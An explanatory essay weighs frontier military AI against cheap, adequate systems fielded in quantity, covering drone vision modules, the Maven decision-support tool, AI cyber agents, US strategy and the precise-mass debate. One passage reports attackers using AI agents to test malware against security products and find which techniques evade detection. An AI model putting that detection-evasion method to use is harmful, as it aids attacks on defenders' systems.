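# Military AI competition: the most capable systems or cheap, reliable ones in quantity

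## What is being compared: advanced and adequate military AI

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human eyes or judgement, such as finding a tank in a video feed, steering a drone after its radio link fails, sorting intelligence, or searching an enemy's computer networks for weaknesses. A force that buys it can seek the most capable systems available, or it can accept systems that do the job well enough and spend the savings on quantity, reliability and quick replacement.

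A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and it usually runs in large data centres. An adequate system meets a task's requirement without being the best available. Whether a system is adequate therefore depends on the task. Software that can follow a truck across an open field may be adequate for striking trucks but useless for telling a military truck from a civilian one. The requirement also changes over time, because an enemy who learns what the software looks for will start to hide or disguise it.

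Defence officials call weapons exquisite when they are very capable but so expensive that they buy few, and attritable when they are cheap enough that their owner accepts losing many. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, place drones on a sliding scale between the two, based on what each drone costs, how easily its owner can replace it and how central it is to the mission. A weapon's price doesn't determine the quality of its software, since a $500 drone can carry good vision software and a fighter jet can fly without any AI.

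"AI" is too broad a word for this comparison. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many military systems that share the label and concludes that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. It quotes the analyst Paul Scharre, who calls AI "a general-purpose enabling technology, like electricity". How good military AI has to be may also differ between software on board a weapon, software for a headquarters and software for attacking networks, which run on different machines and cost very different amounts.

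### Vision and navigation software on board weapons

In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists the jobs that on-board software does in its drones. The software compares the ground below with stored maps, so a drone can find its position without satellite navigation. It picks out equipment and people in the camera image. It also provides terminal guidance, which means it stays locked on the target and steers the drone through the last part of the flight, even if jamming has cut the operator's radio link.

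Software of this sort relies on an edge model, one small enough to run on the device or vehicle that uses it, without a network link. According to *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, developers train the model in a data centre, using large datasets and a great deal of computing power. They then compress it until a small processor such as NVIDIA's Jetson can apply it to new images on the spot.

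Such processors are ordinary commercial products. According to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), Ukrainian specialists have found civilian Jetson Orin modules in Russian Molniya and V2U drones and in a camera-equipped version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone.

A person usually still picks the target. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reports that with the TFL-1, a Ukrainian module, the operator designates a target from up to 1,000 metres away and the drone completes the attack alone. But on the Molniya drones that Russia tested in Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026, software chose the particular object to hit after operators set an area or a target, according to Militarnyi.

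All this costs little per weapon. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) puts the price of a vision module from The Fourth Law, the firm behind the TFL-1, at about $70. A complete drone with the TFL-1 listed at about $448 in September 2025, and the firm has estimated that the module adds 10 to 20 percent to a drone's cost. Other hardware costs more. UAS Vision's *Pentagon Supercharges Ukraine's Drones With 33,000 AI Guidance Systems* describes a $50 million American contract for 33,000 Skynode S modules, or about $1,500 each. Quantities are already large. Rozouvan's *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (2026) reports that the makers began delivering 50,000 drones with that module in July 2026.

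These prices leave out training data, which money alone does not quickly buy. The Ukrainian ministry gives the country's defence companies access to 5 million labelled battlefield frames. It also offers recordings from different weather conditions, times of day and sensors, including thermal cameras. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian engineers often start from existing open-source vision software because low cost often outweighs the benefit of a custom design on an expendable aircraft. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, also spares a small firm the expense of training one from scratch.

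### Decision-support tools for staffs

A decision-support tool helps staff analyse intelligence, find targets or compare plans, and leaves the decision to people. It runs on servers and reaches its users over a military network. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's flagship tool, the Maven Smart System, which in 2024 drew on 179 data sources at the US command for the Middle East alone. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone imagery, much as the software on a drone does. Frontier models are first used in the next step, when large language models, which interpret and produce text, answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of those marks.

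A tool like this is of little use without its data feeds and network, and it also needs computing power cleared for classified data. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), said the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and called the secure alternative "very expensive". The Pentagon also wants some of that computing power in containers close to the fighting, which would reduce dependence on long-distance links.

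The Pentagon raised the ceiling of its Maven contract above $1 billion in 2025, and for fiscal year 2027 it has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management system. These programme-wide sums are not directly comparable to the price of a $70 module, because they pay for a service with more than 100,000 users.

Installing a strong model does not give a staff full use of it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The government's platform offered frontier models too, but the official could not build agents on it or connect it to an email inbox.

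### Software for cyber operations

Cyber software searches computer systems for weaknesses that attackers can exploit or defenders can repair. Much of the newest work uses AI agents. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines agents as systems that carry out complex tasks on their own and adjust their decisions to changing conditions. In a case from June 2026, attackers used several agents to test malicious code against different security products and report which techniques escaped detection.

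The strongest agents rely on frontier models in private companies' data centres, so a state that wants them needs those companies' cooperation. Bearman (2026), in *AI-Cyber Operations*, therefore treats American leadership in this field as a matter for both government and industry. An open-weight model can instead run on the attacker's own machines. Both kinds of agent need a route into the target network and a lot of computing time.

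No aircraft is lost in a cyberattack, and the cost grows with the number and length of the attempts. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step network attack, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The Decoder reports that older models stalled early in these tests however many tokens they used, while the newest kept advancing. An earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, a full-length attempt would cost $2,500, and at that success rate each success would cost about $8,300 on average.

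Whether that is cheap depends on the alternative. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley estimated from the institute's first Mythos results that a human expert would do the same job faster, more reliably and for less money. The estimate uses the prices and success rates of the time, and later models have already done better on the same test. Willison (2026) relays a different lesson from the writer Drew Breunig, that if results keep improving with spending, a defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

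Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees a jump in the offensive cyber capability of the most advanced models, as the title of its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) shows. Cheaper models have improved too. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that researchers are increasingly worried about mid-priced models, which an attacker can afford to run far more often.

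### What "better" covers

One military system can be better than another in several ways, and a system that leads in one may trail in the rest. Peak capability is what the system can do in good conditions. Robustness is how well its performance holds up under jamming, deception, bad weather, damage or unfamiliar conditions. Availability is the share of a force's equipment that works and is ready for use at a given moment. Systems also differ in unit cost, speed of production and ease of repair.

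Take two imaginary drones, with invented figures:

| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of target it recognises | 40 | 5 |
| Hit rate in clear weather | 90% | 75% |
| Hit rate in fog | 30% | 60% |
| Availability | 70% | 95% |
| Unit cost | $2,000 | $500 |

Drone A has a higher hit rate than drone B on a clear day. If one day in five is foggy, A's average hit rate is still higher, at 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, against 72% for B. The rates are equal when a third of the days are foggy. Once availability is counted, B comes out ahead with much less fog than that. Out of 100 drones in store, the force can launch 70 of A or 95 of B, so with fog one day in five it should expect about 55 hits from A or 68 from B. If it spends $100,000 on one type, it should expect 27 hits from A or 137 from B.

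This simple calculation leaves out two things. If only A can recognise the type of target, B will score no hits, however many the force buys. Failures can also coincide, as when fog affects every A on the same morning. A large stock protects against scattered breakdowns, but much less against a weakness that all the drones share.

Production speed starts to matter when a war outlasts the stockpile. Horowitz and Kahn compare Russia's stated aim of making up to 1,000 Geran-2 drones (its version of the Shahed) a day with the American firm Lockheed's hope of raising its capacity to about 500 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles a year. The two weapons do different jobs, and one missile can carry out attacks that one drone could not, so the figures are a better guide to production capacity than to value in battle.

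For software, repair can mean replacing the model. The Pentagon was relying on a single frontier supplier, Anthropic, for its classified systems when the two fell out in early 2026 over limits on how the military could use the company's models. By September, Vincent reports, the department had moved about 90 percent of that work to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on one model was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because the leading AI developer changes so often that any single supplier may fall behind. Even a buyer who wants the most advanced models therefore needs to be able to switch suppliers.

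### Strong models behind cheap weapons

A force does not always have to choose between advanced and adequate AI. The small model on a drone is trained in a large data centre, and a frontier model can help engineers write and test the code around it. Strong models can also help direct cheap weapons already in the field. CSIS describes a demonstration by Palantir, which builds the Maven software, in which detections from drone sensors go to an AI agent that recommends next steps. Across the battlefield, CSIS recommends a hybrid, with decisions made centrally but enough autonomy at the front for units to keep working when their communications links fail.

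Money, engineers and secure computing power are limited. A drone that depends on advice from a distant model loses that advice when jamming cuts the link. Militaries therefore have to decide how much to spend on the strongest model and how much on the weapons and crews it is supposed to help.

### Three views

One view is that the side with the most capable AI models will prevail because it will plan, design weapons and break into networks faster than its rivals can respond. On this view, a wide enough lead could give that side a decisive military advantage, meaning that its rivals could not resist it by force.

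Another view is that having many affordable systems is decisive. Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for accurate, low-cost weapons and sensors in large numbers. He and Lauren Kahn argue that these let even weaker states strain the defences of stronger ones.

Others hold that military advantage depends on the ability to adopt either kind of system. They argue that good technology spreads, so the advantage goes to the force that first learns to buy, test, maintain and fight with it.

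Much of the disagreement is about whether extra capability keeps improving results. A task may have a level of capability beyond which a better model doesn't improve the outcome. Terminal guidance against a vehicle that a person has already selected could well have such a limit. Fighting for control of a computer network is less likely to have one, because each side needs more capability as its opponent gets more skilled.

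The views also differ on how far numbers can make up for lower quality, which in the drone example depends on whether B can recognise the target at all. They differ, too, on how long a lead lasts. If cheaper models catch up within months, the holder of the best model has little time to turn it into an advantage in war. Finally, they differ on what holds armed forces back. A stronger model or a cheaper drone removes the obstacle if it is the technology, but if it is procurement rules, training and unconnected computer systems, neither purchase will do much until those change.

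## The case for having the most capable AI

Supporters of the most capable AI argue that frontier models do today's military work better than smaller models, so a force that uses smaller ones will plan worse and miss more. They also make a much larger claim, that a lead in general-purpose AI will speed up research so much that the leader acquires weapons its rivals cannot match. It is possible to accept the first claim and doubt the second.

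### The American strategy of January 2026

The US government has made fast access to frontier models official policy. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, the department issued two related memoranda the same day.

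The Department of War's (2026) strategy commits it to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth says this takes more than adding AI to existing work. He wants staffs to ask how they would have designed a process or tactic if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way. He also argues for competing in this field in particular because the United States has advantages in AI computing, model development and capital markets, along with two decades of operational data that no other military can reproduce.

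The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months:

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to strikes |
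| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-enabled simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Move deterrence from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work |

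Agent Network, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents depend most directly on large general-purpose models. Swarm Forge pairs elite fighting units with technology companies. When the War Department announced the strategy, it listed AI-powered swarms among the things the projects would develop, so the strategy doesn't rely on large models alone.

Hegseth makes his firmest commitment to frontier AI under the heading "AI Model Parity", where he writes that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. He orders its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the latest models can reach users within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying models. But companies sell publicly released models to many customers, so meeting the deadline would give American forces an edge only over rivals that cannot get the same models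 or take longer to install them.

Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making a model behave as people intend. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also calls adoption rates "decisive variables", which is close to the view that adoption matters more than the technology.

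The slogan has since changed. According to an October notice in Soldier Systems (2026), the mission of the department's Super Intelligence Office is an "SI-First" military. The office supports existing programmes such as Maven, so "super intelligence" here seems to be a new name for AI in general.

### Complexity, context and high-stakes analysis

The 30-day rule rests on the assumption that newer models are worth the trouble of frequent replacement. In *The Military Needs Frontier Models* (Army University Press, 2025), US Army captain Zachary Szewczyk defends that assumption, arguing that smaller models handle complex problems worse than frontier models, lose more of the context, and give weaker support to high-stakes analysis. Szewczyk applies this argument to work including cyber defence and operational planning, and warns against relying on "good enough" AI when a mission depends on the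 answer.

Context is the material a model can take into account at once. Suppose a planner gives a model 300 pages of orders and supply reports, and page 12 contains a warning that a bridge cannot carry tanks. If the model fails to take the warning into account, it may write a fluent plan that sends the tanks over the bridge, and a rushed planner may not notice the mistake.

Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks because errors accumulate. If a task has 50 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the task correctly about 60 percent of the time (0.99 to the 50th power). A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will succeed about 95 percent of the time. A short test would barely reveal the difference between these models. The gap on long tasks is narrower in practice because a model can check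 its own work and people can catch some of its mistakes.

Szewczyk's background is in this kind of work. His *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cyber Education* (2025) describes almost two years of training cyber personnel to handle big data and plan the collection of network data, after a posting in the Army's Cyber Protection Brigade. Analysts there face large volumes of evidence and an opponent who adapts.

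The chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's network operations, told Axios for *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command also intends to deploy the strongest models possible, regardless of politics and even country of origin. It is building systems that let it swap models in case its operators want, for instance, an open-source Chinese one.

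### From faster research to superior weapons

The claim about future weapons comes mainly from people in the AI industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes it in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a more cautious version of the claim. Both have money at stake. Amodei's company sells frontier models, and Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside his essays, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis.

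The argument begins with AI that does AI research. Aschenbrenner expected AGI, meaning AI that can do any remote job, by about 2027. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thought AGI would speed up AI research enough to produce vastly superhuman systems, or superintelligence, about a year later. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own.

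Whoever owns the most capable AI systems can run many copies of them. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the smartest human scientist, inventing day and night. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a data center", and Fortune reports his warning that it may be the most serious national security threat in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

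Some of this research would go into weapons. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, including hacking that cripples much of an enemy's force, swarms of autonomous drones, near-impenetrable missile defences and new weapons of mass destruction. In his view, a country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, whereas superintelligence would speed up work on all such technologies.

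Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in guided munitions, sensors, stealth and tank sights. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

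How large a lead in AI would produce such a gap depends on how much research speeds up. If the leader's weapons research runs *r* times as fast as normal, and a rival's runs at normal speed until it has equally strong AI *L* years later, the rival falls (*r* − 1) × *L* years of ordinary progress behind. From then on, both advance at the same pace. A century of progress in a decade means that *r* is 10, so a three-year lead leaves the rival 27 years behind, which is about the Gulf War gap. Three years is also the upper end of the lead that Aschenbrenner estimates could be decisive. At the same speed, a three-month lead leaves the rival little more than two years behind. For a six-month lead to be worth 20 years, research would have to run 41 times as fast as normal.

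Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improves fast enough to go from roughly human-level to far stronger in that time. The leader might then be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, before building many new weapons.

Aschenbrenner expects the country with the best AI to also have the largest number of cheap weapons. If AI solves robotics, robot workers can build more robot factories, and the leader out-produces its rivals as well as out-inventing them. He writes of millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If he is right, that country would not have to choose between capability and quantity.

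Aschenbrenner also argues that the lead would overcome even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and mass-produced interceptors could stop the missiles that remained. That would make the military advantage fully decisive, because weaker states now rely on nuclear arsenals to resist much stronger ones.

Amodei is less sure that a lead would last. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes an essay in which he argued that if China cannot get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies will have the strongest models, at least for a while. Since AI can help make smarter AI, he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In a passage reproduced in *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek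 Kerfuffle* (2025), he reasoned that even parity would be unsafe for the United States, because China could put more of its talent and capital into military uses and already has a large industrial base.

Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how many frictions could slow things down, but he argues that a decisive advantage does not require godlike technology. The Gulf War supports that argument. It is weaker evidence on timing, because the coalition had already built its weapons in quantity and trained with them, whereas a research boom would start with designs on a computer. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his dated forecasts, judges that they have so far done better on computing and energy than on politics. His military claims concern systems that nobody has yet built.

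### General models and statecraft

In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) make a more guarded case on behalf of OpenAI, which also sells frontier models. They think general models may transform security more than narrow software that recognises images or guides weapons to targets. They add that the two kinds are becoming harder to tell apart as general systems take over specialised jobs.

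They also argue from history that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, for example, was a commercial navigation instrument, but once ships could use it to determine their longitude, European navies could reach countries that had been safe from them.

Pruet and colleagues give a hypothetical example from submarine warfare in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, the same acceleration as in the calculation above. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. Before the last one first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life. No improvement in torpedo guidance software would have an effect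 that large. Pruet and colleagues say that experts disagree about whether the acceleration will happen.

Planning provides a more immediate reason to want a stronger model than the enemy's. A planner's depth is the number of successive decisions whose consequences it can reliably work out in the time available. Many operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until several steps later. Suppose a planner must look seven moves ahead to see the danger in a supply route. A side that sees eight moves ahead can set this trap or avoid it, but a side that sees five will walk into it. The weaker side would have to improve to seven to avoid the trap, and reaching only six would not help. If planning works like this, no fixed level of capability is adequate, because the level a force needs depends on its opponent.

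Pruet and colleagues also expect a group that leads in one AI capability to lead in others. So far, models that improve at mathematics have tended to improve at coding and writing at the same time. If this continues, the group that reaches one important threshold first will also reach many others first.

### What the case needs

The case for having the most capable AI holds only if extra capability keeps improving results in military tasks, the lead lasts, and whoever has the lead can turn it into forces in the field.

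Tests of small against large models can show which present tasks benefit from extra capability. Aschenbrenner's argument could hold even if many of them don't, because it depends on extra capability continuing to help with scientific and engineering work. If a small model already steers a drone as well as anyone needs, a frontier model may still help engineers design a better drone, or a better way to jam the enemy's.

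How long a lead lasts depends partly on how easily rivals can copy a model by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. War on the Rocks describes distillation as a shortcut to near-frontier performance. How much a lead matters also depends on whether AI improves steadily or in jumps. If it improves steadily, a country slightly behind has slightly worse AI, but if it improves in jumps, a small lead could be decisive for as long as it lasts.

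The evidence so far on fielding the most capable AI is mixed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude, a frontier model, through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. But in February the administration had barred Anthropic from federal contracts in a dispute over the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon had made deals with other AI firms, but that it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement.

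The 30-day target also has to fit with the law, and Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* discusses it alongside binding provisions in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Many of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed considered adoption the decisive factor. One, former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

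## The case for cheap systems in large numbers

Supporters of cheap systems argue that ordinary factories and modest software can now produce accurate weapons by the thousand. A force that has them can threaten more places than its enemy can defend, and it can replace its losses while the enemy waits years for new ships and aircraft. On this view, the AI in each weapon only has to be adequate, and after that money is usually better spent on more weapons than on smarter ones.

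### How accuracy became cheap

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a technological lead can do. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) treats the war as a demonstration of an American near-monopoly on precision strike that has since eroded. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, and Joshua Schwartz studies it at Carnegie Mellon University.

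In the Second World War, less than 20 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, so air forces had to drop a great many. Guided weapons changed this, but few countries could use them well. A country also needed satellites or aircraft to find the target, and a bomber, ship or submarine to carry the weapon. Most of this equipment was expensive, and making it work together took highly trained people. Horowitz and Schwartz rated countries on the sophistication of eight such technologies and found a strong American lead since at least the late 1980s. Their statistical analysis suggests that the lead discouraged some rivals from trying to match it. Buying quality over quantity therefore made sense for the United States at the time.

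According to Horowitz and Kahn, commercial manufacturing, advances in AI and autonomy, and easy access to precision guidance have since made precision cheap. Commercial satellites help too. A one-way attack drone is both the carrier and the weapon, so its owner can strike distant targets without a bomber.

Horowitz and Schwartz rank Ukraine 57th in the world by economic output, yet by late 2024 it could make four million drones a year. The United States built about 300,000 military aircraft in all of the Second World War. Most of the Ukrainian drones are tiny by comparison, but each can carry out a separate task, and many can hit a particular vehicle. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, more than 90 countries now operate drones, and over half of those countries are developing or buying armed ones.

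Commanders have traditionally tried to concentrate their forces at the decisive point. The Hoover essay argues that cheap, precise weapons let a force attack many points at once, including bases and power stations far behind the front. The defender then has to protect all of them.

Defence can also cost much more than attack. Analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends to defeat a weapon divided by what that weapon cost the other side. In an interview with James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz said that the US Navy had fired $2 million missiles at Houthi drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 in the Red Sea. The ratio was therefore between 40 and 100. The missile may still be a sensible purchase, since the ship it protects is worth far more than either weapon. But a navy that keeps doing this could run out of missiles before its enemy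 runs out of drones.

Cheap weapons are also easier to change. Horowitz told Lindsay, in *Are We Ready?*, that a military plans to keep its most expensive equipment for generations and so has to be sure it works. It can take more risks with a cheap system because it will replace the system soon. This matters especially for AI because a factory can put new software into next month's drones when the enemy finds a way to fool the current version.

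Weaker states gain the most at first, because they could not previously make accurate long-range attacks. But strong states can copy the method. American engineers reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed-136 to make a drone called LUCAS, which went through the Pentagon's acquisition process in 18 months. Precise mass makes it harder for a strong state to fight a weak one cheaply, but it need not make states equal, because a large industrial economy could eventually build more such weapons than a small one.

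### What a force saves by removing the crew

A crewed combat aircraft needs a cockpit, an oxygen supply and usually an ejection seat. Its pilot needs years of training and then regular flying to stay proficient, which uses fuel and wears out the aircraft in peacetime. An uncrewed aircraft needs none of this, so its owner could keep it in a container, like a missile, until a war starts. Batteries age in storage and old software may not recognise new targets, but storage costs much less than keeping a squadron flying.

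Commanders can also send uncrewed aircraft on missions they would not ask a pilot to fly. The Marine Corps Association's *Military Force Design in an Age of Accelerating Technologic Change* argues that uncrewed systems in general are cheaper to field and that a force can sacrifice them at scale.

*The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (Horowitz, 2026) compares the costs of two American designs for uncrewed ships. The Navy wanted its Large Unmanned Surface Vessel to be able to carry sailors when necessary, so the ship needed beds, kitchens, heating and cooling. The first one was priced at $500 million, and Horowitz considers the crew requirement a key reason. The Defiant, a test ship from the Pentagon research agency DARPA, has no room for a crew and costs about $25 million before the Navy adds weapons or mission systems.

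The Defiant is cheaper partly because it is much smaller. It weighs 240 tonnes, while the Navy planned the other vessel at 1,000 to 2,000 tons. But the Defiant also costs less per ton, at roughly $100,000 compared with $250,000 to $500,000 for the larger ship.

Small ships are easier to build in numbers because they fit into yards that make yachts. Horowitz counts five private American shipyards that build large naval vessels, which are almost fully booked for years, and 86 active smaller yards. A ship of the Defiant's size could carry eight missiles. Horowitz acknowledges that the Navy has not yet shown that such ships are reliable under jamming, cyberattack or the loss of satellite navigation, and suggests using them in safer waters first. A ship with nobody on board may also have to end its voyage because of a breakdown that a crew could repair at sea.

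A remotely controlled drone has no crew on board, but it still occupies a trained pilot on the ground and depends on a radio link. Horowitz told Lindsay that a war with heavy jamming makes more autonomy in weapons close to inevitable. Terminal guidance makes the drone less dependent on the link and lets the pilot turn to the next drone sooner. Modest AI can therefore let a unit use more drones.

### Small models for particular tasks

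Horowitz says precise mass does not depend on frontier models. "You don't need ChatGPT to launch precision weapons", he told Lindsay.

In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, expect the AI that matters most in a war between great powers to be small and made for one task, such as recognising targets, combining data from several sensors, calculating trajectories or assessing the damage after a strike. They dispute the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into training it. They are chiefly criticising American export controls that rely on computing thresholds, but their argument also bears on what a military should buy.

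Advocates of cheap systems judge military AI by whether it lowers the cost of destroying the enemy's valuable equipment. Suppose a $500 drone hits its target 20 percent of the time, so each hit costs $2,500 on average. If a $70 vision module doubles the hit rate to 40 percent, the cost per hit falls to $1,425. A much better on-board computer that cost $570 instead would have to raise the hit rate to about 75 percent to match that. These hit rates are invented, and the result would change if drones or pilots were scarce, or if a miss killed civilians. But the example shows how a small model can provide most of the benefit for much less money.

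Gupta and Reddie give the example of Ukraine, whose armed forces use models with millions of parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. These models are about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They run on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin modules, which have roughly one-fourteenth the power of the company's H200 data-centre chip.

The other example is Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset made for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A weapon that could aim at a ship's radar might leave the ship unable to defend itself even if it stayed afloat. The task is narrow and depends more on the training images than on broad knowledge of the world.

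The Ukrainian example is the stronger evidence because it concerns software in use. A dataset shows that someone prepared to train such a model, but not that a working weapon contains one. Neither example compares a small model with a large one on the same task. Gupta and Reddie's list of dangerous uses also includes finding software vulnerabilities and designing toxic chemicals, where more general models may help more. They also say that they do not consider computing power irrelevant.

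Their thesis is therefore compatible with the argument that frontier models could help design better weapons. Horowitz himself told Lindsay that continuing advances in AI could change warfare more than precise mass has.

### Why advanced weapons remain useful

Some writers draw radical conclusions from cheap precision weapons. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Buy Our Way Out* describes current American land, air and sea forces as increasingly vulnerable to such weapons, and the military analyst T. X. Hammes has written of an end to exquisite weapons. Horowitz, Kahn and Schwartz do not go that far, and they accept that a cheap system is usually less capable than the expensive one whose work it does.

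Horowitz and Schwartz expect submarines and stealthy aircraft to survive because an enemy cannot hit targets it cannot find, however many accurate weapons it has. Expensive weapons can also work with cheap ones. A force can send drones first to overwhelm the enemy's defences, then use an advanced missile against the main target. Russia does something similar in Ukraine, where its one-way drones use up Ukrainian interceptors and reveal the positions of air defences, which helps its more expensive missiles, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank.

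The Hoover essay points out that drone swarms cannot destroy hardened or deeply buried sites. Horowitz therefore favours what he calls a high-low mix of a few advanced, survivable systems and very many cheap ones. He told Lindsay that America's F-35 stealth fighter was "not going anywhere in the short-term".

In practice, the argument is about how to divide the budget. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the United States spends less than 0.5 percent of its defence budget on fielding precise mass. A government spending at that level could increase its purchases many times over and still spend most of its defence budget on traditional forces.

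### Whether drones have revolutionised war

An accurate drone is useless if the enemy shoots it down or jams it. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) argues that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since the 1960s, when better sensors and missiles made it extremely lethal. Drones, like crewed aircraft, have little to hide behind in an open sky. Penetrating good air defences takes intelligence, jamming, decoys and skilled people, all of which are expensive.

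Calcara and colleagues examined wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones had not favoured the attacker, helped the weaker side or made close combat unnecessary.

In Libya, the UN-recognised government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. Its opponents had Russian air-defence systems, and its drone operations stopped completely for a time. They resumed after Turkey sent surface-to-air missiles, skilled personnel and electronic warfare equipment that blinded the opposing defences. In May 2020 the opposing crews switched off their radars, used optical sensors instead and shot down several more drones, but too late to affect the campaign. Foreigners made, supplied and operated all the drones on both sides, so neither side had acquired a cheap air force of its own.

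Azerbaijan had several advantages besides drones when it defeated Armenia in 2020, though the war is often cited as one that drones won. It was already the stronger side and had Turkish help. It used decoys to expose Armenian air defences and sent special forces to mark targets with lasers, while Armenian troops moved in the open by daylight. In the battle for the city of Shusha, fog kept Azerbaijani drones from attacking Armenian armour. Instead, about 400 special forces soldiers, who had marched for five days to get there, fought in the streets.

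The main reply is that these findings concern a different kind of drone. Calcara and colleagues limited their study to medium-altitude, long-endurance drones such as Turkey's TB2, which fly a mission and return. Horowitz and Kahn note that drones in this class can cost millions of dollars and are not disposable. Losing 22 of them is a disaster for a force that has 24. Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month in 2024 but could sustain those losses because most of the drones were cheap and its factories were making more.

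One-way drones do not come back even when they succeed, so loss rates are a poor measure of their value. Their value depends on how many get through, what they destroy and what the whole attack costs. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that an attack can be affordable even if only 10 or 20 percent of the drones succeed. Azerbaijan had more than 200 loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target, but that is far too few to show what thousands a month would do.

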